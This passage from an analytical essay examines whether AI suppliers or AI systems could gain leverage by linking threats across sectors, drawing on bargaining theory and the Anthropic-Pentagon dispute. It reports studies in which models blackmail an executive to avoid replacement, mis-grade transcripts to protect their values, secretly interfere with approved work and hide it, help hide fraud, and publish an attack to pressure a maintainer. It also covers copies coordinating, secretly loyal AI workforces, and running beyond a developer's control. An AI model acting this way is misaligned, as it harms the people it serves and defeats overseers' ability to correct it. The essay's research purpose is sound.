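The outage measures only the harm from losing the service for a day or two, when customers expected it to return and had little reason to replace it. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the outage revealed customers' sensitivity but not their vulnerability. A permanent withdrawal could do far more damage, although a supplier that threatened one in advance would also give its customers time to prepare.

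### Whether competition makes reliance permanent

Several writers argue that competition will stop customers from keeping their engineers or paying for a second system, even if they see the danger of relying on one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) suggests that people could lose influence over the economy, government and culture without any AI system seizing power. These institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI becomes cheaper or better at that work, organisations that keep using people will tend to lose out to those that don't.

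*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes similar pressure on governments. States try to preserve their relative power because no higher authority protects them. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country with more of them could outcompete its rivals, so none can safely hold back. The paper also describes the careful integration of AI into military command as increasingly essential to a country's strength.

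On this argument, if the grid operator keeps engineers who rarely do any scheduling, it pays for them every year but benefits only if the AI service stops. A competitor that dismisses its engineers can charge less. No operator wants to be the only one paying for engineers, even if all of them would prefer that the whole industry kept them. Lee reports that boards, executives and investors are already pushing industrial firms to adopt AI, which leaves less time to test it. This supports the first part of the argument, but it is little evidence of whether firms will be unable to go back to working without AI.

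*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. Lee expects a market correction at some point and asks what would happen to industrial operators if an AI product disappeared overnight. If this happened before firms had lost their skilled staff, it might persuade them to keep some. Later on, firms could be left with neither the AI service nor the people who used to do the work.

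Gradual disempowerment is also a claim about AI in general, whereas leverage requires reliance on a particular supplier. If a hundred companies offered equally good scheduling systems, every human scheduler could lose their job without any one company gaining the power to threaten the grid. The loss of skills still matters because the target can't go back to human schedulers, so its bargaining position depends on how quickly it can switch to another AI system.

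### How easily customers can switch

In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the American military program that later produced the Maven Smart System, after thousands of Google employees protested. The project was about a year old, and Palantir quickly took over the contract. In February 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. By late October, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced Anthropic, although it was using OpenAI's models more widely and had made deals with other AI companies.

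The contrast fits the idea that reliance grows with integration, but there are only two cases, and they involved different work. The news reports that Toh and Mullins cite on the difficulty of removing Claude, Anthropic's model, date from March. They are good evidence that the Pentagon could not replace Claude in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that it was still struggling to do so in October. Even a delay of weeks could matter a great deal to a military at war.

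Buying from several suppliers reduces the leverage of each, provided that the customer can move work between them. The Maven Smart System contains models from several companies, which should make any one of them easier to replace. But the models all run inside a platform that Palantir owns, so this arrangement may transfer leverage from the model developers to Palantir. Similarly, after drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres. This protected them from further strikes, but they still depended on Amazon.

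Open-weight models offer more independence. A developer cannot remotely switch off a copy that a bank runs on its own computers, and the bank can keep using it even if the developer stops releasing new versions. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter suggests that many customers find them good enough for some work, but a grid operator with years of custom software may find it much harder to switch. A bank that runs an open-weight model in a rented data centre still depends on the data centre's owner.

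Evidence that switching is getting easier is mostly indirect, but customers can do a good deal to make it easier for themselves. Lee advises them to record where they depend on AI and to preserve the ability to work without it. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity to manage the data that military models use, and accept that this would be inefficient and expensive at first. A customer that controls its own data can give it to a new supplier without asking the old one.

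Switching is also harder when everyone has to do it at once. The largest provider in the OpenRouter data handled 19 per cent of usage. If it withdrew from every customer, the remaining providers would need about 23 per cent more capacity to replace it (19 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.23). One bank could probably find a new supplier within days, but a whole country's banks, utilities and ministries might have to wait for computing power. The shortage would be far worse if a government ordered all its AI companies to stop serving that country, which would extend the order Washington gave Anthropic in June 2026.

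## Whether an AI system would act as one party and make threats

Linkage is possible when two sectors rely on the same AI system, but someone still has to make the demand and be able to stop both services if the target refuses. A company can do this with a system that has no aims of its own. For an AI system to do it independently, its copies in both sectors would need to share an aim, have a way to pursue it together, and be willing to make threats. Researchers have tested some of these conditions, mostly in games and simulated workplaces.

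### What the holder needs

Models of bargaining usually treat each side as a single decision-maker. This takes for granted that the holder has the same aim in every sector, knows in each sector what is happening in the others, can act in all of them together, and is willing to make threats. The table applies these four requirements to the system that schedules power stations and screens bank transfers. Its entries are inferences from bargaining theory.

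| | One agent doing both jobs | Separate copies of one model | Company or government directing the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | Likely, if the agent keeps one aim across tasks | Same training, but different instructions | The director's own aim |
| Knowledge of the other sector | The agent's own records | Only if the copies share data or messages | Reports from both sectors |
| Acting together | The agent stops both jobs | The copies agree, or reach the same decision separately | One order |
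| Willingness to threaten | Depends on the agent's training and situation | Enough copies must be willing | People decide |

A single agent with both jobs comes closest to the bargainer in the theory. But if it starts each task with no memory of its other work, it is in much the same position as a separate copy. The copy that screens transfers cannot stop work in response to a refusal over the grid if it never learns of the refusal.

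Acting together also gets harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose a joint threat works only if all ten copies serving the two sectors stop, and each copy joins with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If they always make the same decision, the chance is 0.9. For copies of one model, the chance should fall somewhere between these figures, because the copies share their training but have different instructions and information.

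A company that directs the copies can give them an order instead of relying on their agreement. Its difficulty is that its own staff may resist the order.

### Whether copies share an aim

Some of the best evidence of a shared aim comes from an experiment on grading. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one that would have helped a government spy on its citizens. The correct grade was always "non-compliant". The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the developer would use this grade to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

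Five Claude models gave the wrong grade in 62 to 86 per cent of calls, compared with 1 to 14 per cent for four models from other developers. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that a wrong grade would discourage the behaviour the model was presumably protecting, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86 to 17 per cent. Each call was separate, which means that many copies of a model acted towards the same outcome without exchanging messages.

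The comparison between developers is less reliable than the effect of reversing the warning, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models often defend. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 7 per cent, largely because the model declined to give a grade. These copies shared a moral objection that fits their training, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would also all want their supplier to win a longer contract.

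*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) examines whether models treat their own copies as partners. Two players each receive ten points a round and decide how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each point contributed gives both players 0.8 points. A player who cares only about its own score should contribute nothing, at least in a single round. Two copies acting as one party should contribute everything, because together they get back 1.6 points for every point they put in.

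The four models in the study did not behave like one party. When instructed to put collective welfare first, all four contributed less on average if told they were playing against themselves than if told they were playing against "another AI agent". When instructed to maximise their own points, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more against supposed copies. After Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, most of the differences shrank to less than one point out of ten. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their real opponent in these two-player games was a different model.

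More recent work suggests that models often favour agents that share their label rather than actual copies of themselves. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups with a common task. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three-quarters of the votes, and each could message two others in every round. No agent gained anything from electing a leader from its own family.

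When the agents could see each other's family labels, they split into factions along family lines in all 24 experiments. They did so in none of the 12 experiments without visible labels. When the researchers gave every agent a false label, the factions followed the false labels, so the agents evidently did not identify members of their own family by writing style. Visible labels also reduced the groups' success rate from 96 to 81 per cent.

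*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) offers imitation, which does not require loyalty, as an explanation for favouritism. In its experiments on fifteen models, agents mostly copied the behaviour they had seen in their group. Favouritism disappeared when the group's history showed equal treatment, and reversed when it showed the opposite norm. Given a choice between a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, all but the four smallest models preferred the outsider.

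*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured how often twelve models adopted a wrong answer that seven peers had all given. They did so 13.3 per cent of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7 per cent when the peers shared the model's group, and 7.6 per cent when the peers belonged to another group. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the average rates fell to 6.7, 8.1 and 5.6 per cent, and the differences were no longer statistically significant.

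These effects could still matter for linkage. The agent screening transfers might give too much weight to a message from an agent labelled as a copy. But someone could exploit this with a false label, and a preference for messages from one's own group is far from a common plan to pressure a government.

### Coordinating with and without messages

Copies that cannot communicate might still coordinate if each could predict what the others would do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine simple problems. In one, a player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and her partner, Bob, has to guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off as a free signal, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

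The light helps only if both players attach the same meaning to it. If p is the chance that they do, and Bob always guesses, using the light is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so Alice should use the light only if p is above 0.75. There is little reason to think p is that high for two models with no previously agreed code.

Many leading models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently treated "on" as meaning a cat, which let it coordinate with its copies. GPT-5.2, in the role of Bob, took the same signal to mean a dog, and each model described its own reading as the natural one.

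Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. When told that Bob was a copy, it did so about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine problems, even though each was playing with another instance of itself.

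Newer models have not consistently improved. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. This evidence gives little support to the idea that copies of a model will automatically act together because they have the same training.

However, the agents consistently chose to remove the wall after Hayler and colleagues gave them a short text of general principles for coordination. A company could put a similar text in the instructions of every copy, and copies that can exchange messages could agree on a plan themselves. According to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI experiment involving several models communicated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

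Coordination is thus harder for copies that work in isolation than for copies with a common channel. To use linkage, copies would have to agree not just on a signal but on what to ask for, when to stop work and when to resume. Otherwise, the target could receive conflicting demands from different copies.

### An AI workforce loyal to a few people

Coordination is easier if people direct the copies, but those people usually need others to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes this dependence as an important check on power, because even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person or a small group.

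Such loyalty could be open, as when a head of state has military AI put his or her orders first despite legal limits. It could also be secret, if an AI company's leaders built systems that appeared to serve the public while advancing a hidden agenda. Those systems could help design their successors, so a few compromised ones could eventually produce a whole workforce with the same loyalty. The leaders could also keep the most capable systems for themselves.

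In any of these cases, the holder would be the people whom the AI workforce serves. They would set the aim and give the orders, and the copies would only have to obey. Davidson and colleagues' argument is a forecast, because it concerns coups and systems more capable than top human experts in fields such as weapons development. But linkage requires much less than a coup, since the leaders of an AI company could demand a contract from a government without taking control of it.

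Loyal AI staff could also remove the internal resistance that makes linkage difficult for ordinary organisations. The employee protests that led Google to leave Project Maven could not have happened if AI systems that obeyed only the chief executive had done the employees' work. Similarly, a payments division managed by such systems would be less likely to object when the company risked the division's customers to win a grid contract.

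Current models do not obey every order. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the founder of a failing company asked an AI agent to help hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to hide it in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the founder's investors. A director who wanted help with a threat could therefore find some models much more useful than others.

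Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. The user was the holder, because he chose the demand and would have received the concession.

A model's refusal to help would matter less if the threat were only to withdraw a service, because the company could write to the government and turn off the servers itself.

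### The blackmail experiments of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model would make a threat on its own initiative. The study examined "agentic misalignment", in which a model independently chooses harmful actions to achieve its goals. According to iAfrica, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers and gave each one access to a fictional company's emails and the ability to act without approval.

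In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. Most of the models threatened to expose the affair to prevent the replacement. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. VentureBeat gives a range of 65 to 96 per cent for leading models from the major companies.

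The researchers also added instructions, such as not to jeopardise human safety, which reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*. In a more extreme scenario, models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Cancelling the alert would have removed an obstacle without winning a concession from anyone, so it is weaker evidence about bargaining than the blackmail is.

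Blackmail of this kind is a form of issue linkage because it connects a harm on one issue to a demand on another. The link was tactical in Haas's sense, since the affair had nothing to do with which AI system the company used. No one had told the models to blackmail anybody, so the experiment is evidence that a language model can devise a linked threat as well as make one.

The experiment differs from the grid and payments example. The models' leverage came from a secret they had read in the emails, which is closer to the panopticon effect than to the chokepoint effect. They did not threaten to stop work the company relied on. Each model acted alone against a single person, so the experiment could not show whether copies in different sectors would join a threat.

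### Whether the scenario was too contrived

Anthropic called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived", according to Fortune, and critics have made a similar objection to the blackmail scenario. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers had become attached to their animals and relied on impressive anecdotes. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

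Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a model can do (capability) from how inclined it is to do it (propensity). They point out that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways of reaching its goal. The results show that models can produce blackmail, but show little about how often they would do so in ordinary use.

The study's defenders reply that it was a stress test and was presented as one. Developers had trained these models not to harm people, even in odd or fictional situations, so a clear failure in such a situation exposed a gap in the training. They agree that estimating how prone models are to such behavior requires proper control conditions.

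Both positions are compatible with the figures. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time in a scenario designed to encourage it, so applying that rate to a system that runs a power grid would be a mistake. But an AI supplier's customers have some reason to care about rare situations too, since a single joint threat could do serious damage.

Anthropic's later research supports part of each argument. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations, whereas the test had the model act through software tools. The paper suggests that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name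 other than Claude.

### What changed by 2026

Training has reduced this behaviour considerably, but the kind of training matters. Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 on three tests, one of them for blackmail. Training the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the average rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice on ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.

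A low score on the blackmail test can be falsely reassuring. After training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A model that has learned not to threaten to expose an affair may still threaten to suspend a payments service.

Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in models from 2026. In one simulation, an AI agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Most other models interfered openly or not at all. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work in 13 runs but told the team what it had done.

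These models came closest to withdrawing a service when they openly put work on hold. This resembles a strike, and it would become leverage if a model offered to resume work in return for a concession. Secret sabotage is less like bargaining, because a model that can secretly bring about a result has no reason to demand it.

These rates do not estimate what the models would do in real offices, because Lynch and colleagues searched for situations that produced failures and tailored some of them to particular models. Some models also suspected they were being tested, which makes their behaviour outside the tests harder to predict.

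One case of pressure by an AI agent happened outside a simulation. According to Lynch and colleagues, an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives AI models broad access to a user's tools, offered a change to the charting library matplotlib. When a volunteer who maintained the library rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. The agent used harm to his reputation to seek a concession over software, but it carried out the harm immediately instead of threatening to do so if he refused. It acted without other copies of itself and did not use a service he depended on as leverage.

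### Negotiation in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy gives a model more room to bargain than blackmail scenarios, which usually offer it one obvious threat. Players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, without binding promises, and then reveal their moves at the same time. A player could offer help in the Balkans in return for a retreat in Scandinavia, or threaten an attack in one region to win a concession in another, so the game is a natural place to look for linkage.

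Language models often break their promises when they play the board game Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack. They kept promises to defend or stay neutral more often, perhaps because those were easier to keep. They were also more likely to betray their immediate neighbours.

Broken promises matter for threats as well as offers, because a joint threat includes an implicit promise that the services will continue if the target gives in. A government that expected the supplier to break this promise would have little reason to concede. The figures do not cover how often the models made threats or whether they linked a demand in one region to a threat in another.

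In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1, a strong planner for its time, scored much worse when the players could negotiate, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. An analysis of 1,864 messages found that the models' messages largely matched their stated objectives but often followed simple patterns instead of adapting to betrayals and new alliances. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so their difficulties are poor evidence about current systems.

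Classifying the messages themselves would be a more direct measure. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to label tactics such as reassuring another player or discussing a planned move, and examines how they relate to success. Researchers could count linked threats the same way if they recorded both what each player threatened and what it demanded in return.

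Even then, Diplomacy would be an imperfect guide to AI suppliers. It is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player loses, the others gain between them, but an AI supplier and its customer can both lose when a service stops. A model that readily carries out threats in Diplomacy might be more cautious if doing so cost its own side money.

### What researchers have not tested

None of these experiments tested whether an AI system working in two sectors would tie a threat in one to a demand in the other. The blackmail study tested whether a single agent that held a secret would make a linked threat. Hayler and colleagues tested coordination, but their experiment had no outside party to pressure. The published promise counts from Diplomacy do not separate linked threats from other bargaining.

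They also leave open what would happen if the target were an AI agent, such as one that a ministry might use to negotiate its contracts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), which concerns dangers that arise when AI agents interact, draws on research into commitment and extortion. Bargaining theory suggests that a supplier's agent could learn from repeated dealings which threats made the ministry's agent concede, and use them again. If many ministries used copies of the same agent, a threat that worked on one might work on all. This is an inference, and it assumes that the supplier's agent would be willing to make threats.

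An experiment on linkage could use the earlier example of the grid and the payments network. In the first version, a single agent would run both services. In the second, two copies would run them and could exchange messages. In the third, the copies would be unable to communicate, and in the fourth, a person would direct them. Researchers could compare each version with a control in which the system ran only the grid. None of the instructions would mention threats, and the agents would have other ways to pursue a better contract.

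Changing the size of the demands would help distinguish strategic linkage from a general tendency to write threatening messages. In the original example, the grid demand leaves enough slack to support the payments demand, so a joint threat can win both. If the loss from meeting the grid demand is 10 instead of 3, no slack remains and linkage gains nothing. An agent that understood its position would link the demands in the first case and have no reason to in the second.

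## Why linked threats fail

An actor that is able and willing to stop services in two sectors may still gain nothing. The target may doubt the threat, retaliate, or find another supplier or allies. Most of the evidence comes from states and firms, but in one 2026 dispute the target was an AI company.

### Threats the target doubts

In the earlier example of the grid and the payments network, a joint threat won both demands because refusing would cost the government 12 and giving in would cost it 9. This assumed that the supplier would really stop both services. Suppose the government thinks there is only a chance q that it would. Refusing then costs 12q on average, so the government gives in only if

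12q > 9, or q > 0.75.

A threat over the grid alone, with a loss of 10 and a demand of 3, works if q is above 0.3. If the government puts q at 0.5 whether or not the threats are linked, the supplier could win its grid contract by threatening the grid alone, but would lose it by linking that threat to the payments demand.

The government also has reason to find a joint threat less credible. A supplier that only stops scheduling power stations keeps its income from the banks, while one that carries out a joint threat loses its income from both sectors. Once the government has refused the supplier's demand, the supplier gains nothing in that dispute by stopping the services. It might stop them anyway to convince other customers that its threats are serious. But those customers would also learn that they could lose a service because of a dispute in another sector, and some would start looking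 for alternatives.

Bringing in a second issue can also look like weakness, a risk Morrow analysed in *Signaling Difficulties with Linkage in Crisis Bargaining* (1992). In a crisis, each state is unsure how willing the other is to fight. A concession on a second issue might settle the dispute and benefit both states. But a state that is ready to fight has less need to offer one, so the offer suggests the state is not ready, and its opponent may hold out for more. States may therefore avoid proposing deals that would help both.

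Morrow studied offers, so extending his argument to threats is an inference. If a supplier in a dispute over the grid suddenly threatens to stop serving the banks, the government might conclude that the supplier doesn't dare stop the grid work. The supplier would reveal less by linking the two services from the start, for example in one contract.

### Retaliation with rare earths

When President Trump sharply raised tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025, China was able to retaliate. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. Car motors and missiles need these magnets, and China refined about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May.

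The two governments agreed a truce over tariffs that month, but China issued the licences slowly. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software, among other goods. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States lifted the software restrictions in early July. Later in July, the United States said it would let Nvidia resume selling the H20, an AI chip it had restricted in April, to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the agreement on magnets.

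The same thing happened on a larger scale in the autumn. In late September, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions, which cover chip technology, to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October, China announced much wider rare-earth controls that would have covered some products made abroad. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its new controls and the United States suspended its ownership rule, each for a year.

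American officials had long presented their chip controls as a security matter that was not open to negotiation. Rare earths were probably not the only reason they changed course on the H20, since Nvidia had lobbied for the sales and some officials wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. The October exchange was more direct because each side suspended a specific measure.

China's controls hurt its own exporters too. A target can improve its terms by retaliating, even if both sides lose, as long as the side imposing the controls loses more. By inference, a government could respond to a threat to its grid and banks by freezing the supplier's assets or revoking its licence to operate. That risk would deter a supplier with data centres in the country more than one that served it entirely from abroad.

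### How quickly alternatives reduce power

The United States also began looking for other sources of rare earths. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Such projects take years, but they can reduce a supplier's power well before they replace most of what it supplies.

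Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger found that a hegemon can lose as much power when its control falls from 95 to 85 per cent as when it falls from 85 to 50 per cent. This is because, in their formula, the loss a hegemon can inflict rises with log(1/(1 − Ω)), where Ω is the share it controls.

| Share controlled | log(1/(1 − Ω)) | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | |
| 85% | 1.90 | 1.10 |
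| 50% | 0.69 | 1.20 |

The target's loss from a cut-off depends on how much supply it has left. When the hegemon's share of supply falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the supply outside its control triples, from 5 to 15 per cent. When its share falls from 85 to 50 per cent, the outside supply slightly more than triples again, to 50 per cent.

The formula assumes that the outside supply can do the same work. MP Materials' mine contains mostly light rare earths, which cannot simply replace the heavier ones that China restricted in April. Similarly, a grid may need a single AI system to schedule every power station, so a backup that could schedule only 15 per cent of them might be of little use in an emergency. A bank, by contrast, could use a second system to screen just its most important transfers.

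### Targets that join forces

Linkage can also bring together targets that would have yielded separately. Suppose an AI supplier wants transaction records from ten banks, and handing them over would cost each bank 3. Together, the banks could build a backup screening system for 20, which is far too expensive for one bank alone. If the supplier approaches each bank privately, all ten may give in.

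Suppose the supplier threatens to stop screening for all ten banks if any of them refuses. It has to tell them all, and once they know, they can split the cost of the backup at 2 each. They would still have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others pay. The supplier could also divide them by offering a few banks better terms.

A joint threat can create opponents among people the holder wants nothing from, because they stand to lose a service or a business partner. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had this effect.

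### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

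On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide its services without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential.

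Hegseth's ultimatum is an observed case of a government using issue linkage against an AI company. It put Anthropic's sales to health and housing agencies and its dealings with private companies at risk over one term in military contracts.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. But both gave the military up to six months to phase out Claude, which shows that an immediate break would have hurt the government itself. On 4 March, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

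Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The company still did not give in. It argued that its limits were essential to its founding purpose, so by its own account, conceding would have harmed it more than losing the business.

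The courts gave Anthropic another reason to hold out. If a target thinks there is an even chance that a judge will quickly lift a punishment, the harm it expects from that punishment falls by almost half. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

The breadth of the threat also brought Anthropic allies. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members were losing contracts and partnerships and feared similar treatment. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the docket in a separate appeals case lists more than a dozen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed one of the briefs for Anthropic, although OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon. They acted in a personal capacity, so the brief does not show that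 their employers would have joined Anthropic in resisting the threat.

### Whether a supplier's limits amount to a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In his account, the company was the coercer, using the military's reliance on Claude to impose its own policies. The government's best evidence came from a negotiating session in December 2025 where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly rely on a system if its supplier might decide, in the middle of an operation, whether to permit a lawful use.

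Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

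On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found no dispute that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical means to enforce the limits in its contract.

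Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, replied that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had written the only brief for the government in the appeals case.

Lin's ruling did not remove the label. In early September, Michael said the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Hegseth had based his formal determination on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review the designation under the second law.

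On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had good intentions. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

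The two courts were partly looking at different periods. Anthropic could not interrupt a model that was already running, so the Pentagon was not sensitive to a sudden withdrawal. The Pentagon could still be vulnerable over several years if it needed successors to that model and Anthropic decided how to train them. A bank or grid operator that runs a model on its own computers could be in the same position.

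On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

The threat did not change Anthropic's position, but it may have influenced others. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, raises a similar concern about coercion in government contracting in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If this concern is justified, the government could gain from carrying out a threat that failed, because the next supplier would be more likely to believe a similar threat.

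### An AI system that needs chips, power and permission

An AI system that made threats on its own behalf would face all four difficulties, although this is an inference. It needs chips, electricity, and permission from the people who control both. Those people could stop it even if they were less capable than it is. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models within hours of receiving a government order.

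A target would have reason to doubt an AI system's threats if the developer would probably shut the system down or retrain it for carrying them out. The threats would be more believable if the system could run somewhere its developer did not control, or if it prioritized winning the concession over continuing to operate. By retraining the system, the developer might remove the aim that led to the threat, and no country can retaliate against another in that way.

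The target could switch to another company's model or to an earlier version of the one making the threat. An earlier version might do the work less well, but it could run with the same software and data. It might also share the aim behind the threat, which would make it a poor substitute.

An AI system that threatened several sectors would also give banks, utilities, ministries and its developer a shared reason to stop it. But if they needed the system to keep hospitals and power stations working, they might disagree about how soon to turn it off.

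### When people keep leverage over AI

Mohseni's model, published in November 2026, examines how long people could keep such leverage as AI becomes more capable. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity and AI as two bargainers dividing one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Human welfare is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1. If AI makes resources four times as productive, s becomes 4. People are then as well off as before when 4x = 1, so they need a quarter of the resources.

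Three other quantities determine whether they can get it:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity it would keep without human work and institutions.
- γ is the cost of conflict for the AI, the output it would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its potential output.
- δ is the cost of conflict for people, the fraction of their welfare before AI that they would lose.

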